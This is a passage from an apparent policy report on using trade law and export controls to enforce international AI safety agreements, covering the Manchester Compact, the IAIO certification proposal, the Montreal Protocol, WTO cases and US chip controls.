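### The Manchester Compact and the US–China dialogue

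The most prominent safety commitments that governments now seek are outside trade law. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, a group of major economies that includes both the United States and China. Britain will lead the group in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene.
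- Developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. The aims on incidents and independent checks resemble paragraphs 2 and 3 of the draft article but have no deadlines or definitions yet. G20 declarations are also not legally binding. Britain may struggle to get even a strong declaration, since the group's most recent text on the subject, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued in North Carolina in September, opens with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth.

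The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

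Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed both AI and tariffs when they met again in Shenzhen in November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI and talks on about $60 billion in tariff reductions. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trade agreements normally exempt military matters, so they could add little to that promise.

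A trade agreement could make parts of the Manchester Compact binding on the governments that want this. Britain could propose the institute's standards as an annex to its existing agreements with countries such as Singapore and Australia, with a deadline for reporting incidents and a panel to hear complaints. Britain would not need the consent of the whole G20, and a later G20 text could borrow definitions that officials had already used.

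If reporting an incident through the US–China channel could lead to higher tariffs, both governments would have a reason to stay silent, which is the main danger in an emergency. In a trade deal, the two countries could promise not to restrict trade because of an incident the other has promptly reported. The deal could also specify which incidents count and how quickly each side must call. Neither government could easily verify that the other had reported everything, but honest reporting would at least no longer carry a commercial penalty.

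## Could trade restrictions enforce an AI safety agreement?

A treaty binds only the governments that accept it, but a dangerous AI model could come from a country that stayed out. Other governments can pressure that country by refusing to buy its products or to sell it the hardware its developers need. Environmental treaties have used trade restrictions this way for decades, and in 2023 researchers proposed doing the same for AI.

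### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify jurisdictions, in most cases countries, for how well they regulate AI. Most of the twelve authors came from universities and research institutes, and two worked for Microsoft. The plan leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services. It has five parts:

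1. **Standards.** The IAIO agrees on minimum safety standards with national regulators, companies and outside experts.
2. **National law.** Each country licenses the development of models above a computing threshold, for example 10²⁴ operations. It also licenses the companies that train them and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre may not sell computing power to an unlicensed developer.
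3. **Certification.** The IAIO checks whether a country has adopted the standards and can enforce them.
4. **Imports.** Members refuse AI products if any part of the supply chain runs through an uncertified country.
5. **Exports.** Members withhold chips, models and other AI inputs from uncertified countries.

The IAIO could not punish anyone. Countries would do the enforcing through their own trade laws, as they do in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines. If a country falls short of the agency's standards, the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

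Certifying countries rather than developers also helps protect commercial secrets. National regulators would inspect the developers, so the IAIO's staff would need less access to a company's algorithms or weights, and rival governments would have fewer chances to use inspectors as spies. This protection is incomplete because people who set standards for the most advanced models need to know something about how developers build them.

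In a stronger version of the plan, a country must write the import and export bans into its own law before the IAIO will certify it. Governments often leave treaty violations unpunished because each hopes that another will take on the burden. With the bans in law, a government that wanted to spare a violator would have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate. But if one important country left, others might follow, and the stronger agreement could be reduced to the weaker version or collapse.

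### What would a country gain by joining?

A certified country could sell AI products to other members and buy chips from them. This access is worth little while the group is small but becomes hard to refuse once most large markets belong. Companies already under strict rules might also lobby for other countries to join, as DuPont did with ozone-depleting chemicals.

Trager and colleagues support trade penalties by citing a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others of how well treaties work. The study found that treaties about trade and finance most reliably achieved their aims, but this does not prove that adding a trade ban makes a safety treaty work. It did, however, find that enforcement mechanisms were the most promising way to improve other kinds of treaty.

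The aviation record is similarly suggestive. Airliner accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew several thousandfold. But aircraft also became much better, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes.

Later proposals have concentrated on chips. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggested a group of countries that would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with others, and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting them. Sharing benefits gives a country a reason to join besides the fear of losing trade. In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues found that older security agreements also offered benefits to members. The international bodies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons both help members with peaceful uses of the technology they police.

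Members would have to give up more under other proposed treaties, which makes countries that don't join a bigger problem. Scholefield and colleagues describe several proposals that would allow only a joint international laboratory to build models above a certain size. Few governments would close their own companies' largest projects if a country outside the treaty could continue and sell the results to them.

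### The Montreal Protocol

The most encouraging precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. The ozone layer protects every country, including those that do nothing to preserve it, so each government had a reason to leave the cost to others. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note for the talks on a plastics treaty, describes trade rules against countries outside a treaty as a remedy for this kind of free riding and a reason to join.

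Under the Montreal Protocol, parties had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties from 1990 and exports to them from 1993 (UNEP, *Article 4*). They also had to list products containing the chemicals and, unless they objected to the list, stop importing those products from non-parties. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that from 1993, exporting countries also had to count sales to non-parties as part of their own consumption, which the treaty capped. This gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join.

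By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the protocol. In a study of the trade rules, Brack concluded that they had contributed significantly to attracting members. Financial help and ten extra years to phase out the chemicals also attracted developing countries, and substitutes turned out to be cheaper than industry had predicted. Safe AI has no equivalent of a substitute chemical that does the same job at a similar price.

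According to Brack, the negotiators later disagreed about whether the bans were mainly meant to get countries to join the treaty or to stop factories from moving to countries outside it. An AI agreement would need to do both, since a developer can train a model in a foreign data centre without moving its staff.

The protocol also asked its parties to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them. Electronics factories, for example, used CFCs as a solvent. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, the parties concluded that such a ban was "not feasible" for the time being ("at this stage") and asked a technical panel to keep reviewing the idea. InforMEA's *Decision V/17* (1993), an entry in a database of environmental treaties, dates the decision to 19 November 1993. The decision gives no reasons, but one likely reason is that a circuit board cleaned with a CFC looks the same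 as any other.

### Could border checks find uncertified AI?

Under the plan for the IAIO, members would require "any AI involved in product development" to come from a certified jurisdiction, even if the finished product contained no AI. The parties to the ozone treaty gave up this kind of ban.

| What crosses the border | Ozone example | AI example | Could inspectors find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
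| The controlled item | A cylinder of CFCs | A shipment of chips | Usually, though smugglers evade controls on both |
| A product that contains it | A refrigerator | A household robot | Often, if the maker must identify the model inside |
| A product made with it | A circuit board cleaned with CFCs | A jacket that a model helped to design | Almost never |

Goods made with uncertified AI are even harder to detect than goods made with CFCs. A factory has to buy its solvent from a supplier, which creates a sales record, but a designer can download a free model without creating one. Many companies now use AI in some of their work, so the ban could apply to almost any import.

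Members could rely on paperwork instead. Trager and colleagues point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies each company that handles a piece of wood between the forest and the shop. An importer could declare which models its suppliers had used, and auditors could check the suppliers' bills and computer logs. This might work for a large drug company that already keeps detailed records for regulators. It would be a heavy burden for a clothing importer with hundreds of small suppliers, and it would make nobody safer, because designing a jacket with an uncertified model doesn't make the jacket dangerous. An AI agreement should leave out this category of goods, as the ozone parties did.

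Some people could use a foreign connection to reach an uncertified developer's service online. But a government can order app stores, payment companies and large business customers to stop dealing with the developer, which would cost it most of its income in that market.

Downloadable weights are much harder to control. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its newest model, and other companies, including Microsoft, were offering copies from their own servers. A developer that gives its weights away also earns little from the copies, so it loses less from an import ban.

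Training a model takes far more computing power than running one, so trade restrictions are most useful before a model exists, when its developer still needs thousands of chips. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who describe computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Restrictions will become less useful as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for training.

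### The shrimp case

An import ban based on how other countries regulate AI would probably breach the most-favoured-nation rule and GATT's Article XI, which forbids most bans on imports and exports, so WTO members would need an exception. Trager and colleagues conclude in an appendix on trade law that the restrictions would probably pass the necessity test if they reduced the danger. The appendix cites *US–Gambling* but not *US–Shrimp*, which is a closer precedent because it also involved certifying countries.

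Under a 1989 law, the United States banned shrimp imports from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles, which drown in shrimp nets. American boats had to fit their nets with a device that lets turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that a government may sometimes make access to its market depend on an exporting country's policies. It found that the ban fitted the exception for conserving natural resources, partly because the turtles migrate through American waters.

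The United States lost because it had applied the ban unfairly:

- It required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, without considering their different conditions.
- It refused shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boat had used the device.
- It negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no serious effort to negotiate one with the complainants.
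- It gave some countries three years to adjust and others four months.
- Its officials gave rejected countries no hearing and no written reasons.

The United States then agreed to certify programmes comparable in effectiveness to its own and offered talks to the countries in the region. Malaysia complained again, but in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised system.

An AI certification scheme could meet most of these conditions. An international body would set the standards, which would answer the complaint about imposing one country's programme if outsiders had a real chance to take part. The IAIO could accept different laws that achieve the same result, give reasons for each refusal and allow every country the same time to adjust. The link to the importing country would be at least as strong as it was for turtles, since people anywhere can use a dangerous model against targets in that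 country.

Certifying whole countries would be the weakest point of such restrictions. A careful developer in an uncertified country might have passed every test, and refusing its model would resemble refusing shrimp caught with a turtle excluder device because the boat came from an uncertified country. Members could reduce this risk by letting such a developer apply directly for approval.

The stronger version of the plan would also be harder to defend. A country with excellent safety laws could still lose access for refusing to boycott others, even though that refusal has no bearing on whether its own models are safe. The Montreal Protocol has a similar condition. It exempts non-parties from the trade bans if a meeting of the parties finds that they comply fully with its controls, and those controls include the trade bans. No government has tested this condition in a WTO dispute.

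### A waiver for conflict diamonds

WTO members can avoid such legal arguments by agreeing in advance that a trade ban is allowed. They did this for conflict diamonds, which rebel groups in countries such as Sierra Leone and Angola sold to pay for wars. Under the Kimberley Process, which began in 2003, participating countries trade rough diamonds only with each other and only in sealed containers with a government certificate. In May 2003 the WTO's General Council waived the GATT rules that the scheme might breach, without deciding whether a waiver was necessary. Members later renewed the waiver.

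Expulsion from the Kimberley Process was a serious penalty. In 2004 the scheme removed the Republic of the Congo because it could not explain how it exported far more diamonds than it appeared to mine. The country tightened its controls and returned in 2007.

A waiver for AI would be much harder to get than the one for diamonds. The WTO's founding treaty lets three-quarters of the members grant a waiver, but in practice they decide by consensus, so a country that expected to be denied certification could block it. Many governments would defend their own AI companies, whereas few wanted to defend rebels' diamonds. The diamond scheme also began with support from the industry and most of the countries that traded in rough diamonds. A waiver for AI would be realistic only after the main AI powers had agreed on the standards, and it would then mainly prevent complaints from smaller countries.

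### Can governments simply claim national security?

GATT has a separate exception for security in Article XXI, and GATS has a similar one. A government may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or is taken in time of "war or other emergency in international relations". Both agreements also permit action under the UN Charter to maintain peace, so a trade ban ordered by the Security Council would be lawful, but the United States and China can each veto such an order.

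A WTO panel first interpreted the exception in 2019, in *Russia–Traffic in Transit*. After its conflict with Ukraine began in 2014, Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review a security measure. The United States, a third party in the case, agreed that the exception is self-judging, meaning each government decides for itself whether it applies.

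The panel disagreed but still ruled for Russia. It held that a panel must decide objectively whether an emergency exists, such as armed conflict or a serious international crisis. Ordinary political or economic differences between countries do not qualify. If there is an emergency, the government may define its own security interests, as long as it does so in good faith and its measures have a plausible connection to those interests.

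By that test, a ban on uncertified AI would be hard to justify against a friendly country with a weak regulator. A government might have a better case against a hostile country, or if it had evidence that a particular model was helping people make weapons. A general fear of what future models could do would probably not count as an emergency in international relations.

The United States has never accepted the ruling. In 2022 other panels rejected its security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs, and it appealed to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case. In practice, the United States can therefore use the security exception without losing a final ruling. But if every government may decide for itself when the exception applies, China or any country that wanted to protect a local company could also block American AI models on security grounds. An AI agreement would do better to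 rely on the general exceptions, where members have to show that their restrictions are fair.

### The chip controls already in use

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, saying China could use them to develop weapons and modernise its armed forces. China asked for WTO consultations that December, arguing that the controls broke the most-favoured-nation rule and the ban on export restrictions. The United States answered that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. No panel is known to have ruled on the complaint.

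Chinese developers could still rent chips in data centres abroad. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify who their foreign customers are and report any that train large AI models capable of helping with cyberattacks. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 goes further by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A government that cannot inspect every internet connection can still regulate remote access through the owners of large data centres, who know their biggest customers. The data-centre licences in the plan for the IAIO would work in much the same way.

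The effect of the controls is difficult to measure. The World Internet Conference argues that they have not stopped AI from spreading and have made countries less willing to cooperate on safety. Its contributors include Chinese companies that the controls affect, but Chinese developers have indeed published some of the strongest open-weight models. There is also evidence that the controls slow those developers down. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

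None of these controls depends on how safely a developer works. A Chinese laboratory would be denied the chips even if it passed every safety test, while an American one could buy them without running any. The controls are meant to preserve a lead, which their supporters argue also helps safety because the leader can slow down and test its models. That is true only if the leader uses the time for testing, which export controls do not require.

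In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that came closer to rewarding good conduct. It would have let some countries and companies buy more chips if they met security requirements, mainly to prevent theft and smuggling. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. The government therefore eased its controls in exchange for money, when it could have asked for safety commitments.

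Export controls tied to safety would need to offer a credible reward for compliance as well as threaten a penalty. Trager and colleagues treat certification as necessary but not sufficient for receiving chips, because governments would still have other reasons to refuse exports. China could then meet every standard and still receive no chips, so it would have little reason to try. The United States might instead offer certified Chinese developers computing time in monitored data centres outside China, and cut off access if they broke the rules. Many in Washington would oppose even that, because the computing power could also strengthen a military rival.

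### Who would have to join?

The answer depends on which restriction members use. A small group of countries would be enough to start restricting chips. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, a Taiwanese company makes them, South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and a Dutch company builds the most advanced manufacturing machines. Japan supplies other essential equipment and materials. If one of these countries refused to take part, buyers might get around the controls. China is also developing its own chips, so the group's influence over it may not last.

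The members would need a way to update their control lists without giving each member a veto, because a new chip can be on sale long before a group that needs consensus agrees to control it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some 40 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, decides by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia, a member, has blocked updates to the arrangement's lists.

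An import ban would be effective only if the countries imposing it were large markets. The EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and South Korea could together threaten serious losses for a developer that wanted to sell to their companies. But they could not cut off American developers' supply of chips, and the United States has already used tariff threats against digital rules it dislikes. A group without the United States would have to decide whether to declare it uncertified, even though it is home to many of the leading developers.

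If the United States joined but China did not, the scheme could restrain most developers outside China. It would have much less effect on China, which has a huge home market, some chips of its own and developers that publish their weights. If both joined, the threat of trade restrictions would mostly serve to keep other countries from becoming havens for unlicensed training. This is close to what happened with ozone. American industry used a third of the world's CFCs in 1987, but the US government already favoured international controls, so the trade bans did not have to force the largest economy to accept limits it opposed. They helped to bring in countries that had less to lose from joining.

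### Retaliation

China has shown that it can retaliate against chip controls. In December 2024, the day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in chips and military equipment. In October 2025, China announced much wider controls on rare earths, a group of metals needed for motors, electronics and weapons. Within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce in which China suspended the new controls and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many more Chinese-owned companies.

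A country that lost its certificate under a safety agreement could retaliate by cutting off minerals, raising tariffs or blocking the members' own AI services, and it would target the members most likely to give in. Members could promise to share the losses, for instance by opening their markets to goods the country had stopped buying. They could also begin with small penalties, such as refusing government contracts to uncertified developers, and ban trade only for serious and repeated failures.

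### Poorer countries

Poor countries would be the most exposed to the scheme, although a rich country would be best able to ignore it. A government with few AI specialists might lose its certificate because it could not complete an audit, even if no company there had trained a large model. Trager and colleagues propose letting the IAIO inspect companies on behalf of such governments and help them build their own regulators. They also want the IAIO or a separate body to share safe AI technology with these countries.

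Experience with financial rules suggests that this help would be essential. The plan draws on the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that when the task force put a country on its "grey list", foreign capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP. A country can suffer this loss even if its government is trying to comply, because banks and investors avoid the whole country.

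The wording of the import rule would also matter. Trager and colleagues propose in one place that every country in an AI product's supply chain must have a certificate, and in another that only the AI itself must come from a certified jurisdiction. Suppose a Kenyan company adapts a certified American model to diagnose crop diseases and sells the service in Europe. If Kenya had no certificate, the company would lose its European customers under the first wording. It could probably keep them under the second, though officials would have to decide whether adapting a model counts as training one.

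The second wording is fairer and only slightly less safe. Members could go further and exempt any country that has no data centre above the licensing threshold, since nobody could easily train a frontier model there. Such a country could buy ordinary quantities of chips without a certificate, and would need one only if a company wanted to build a data centre above the threshold there.
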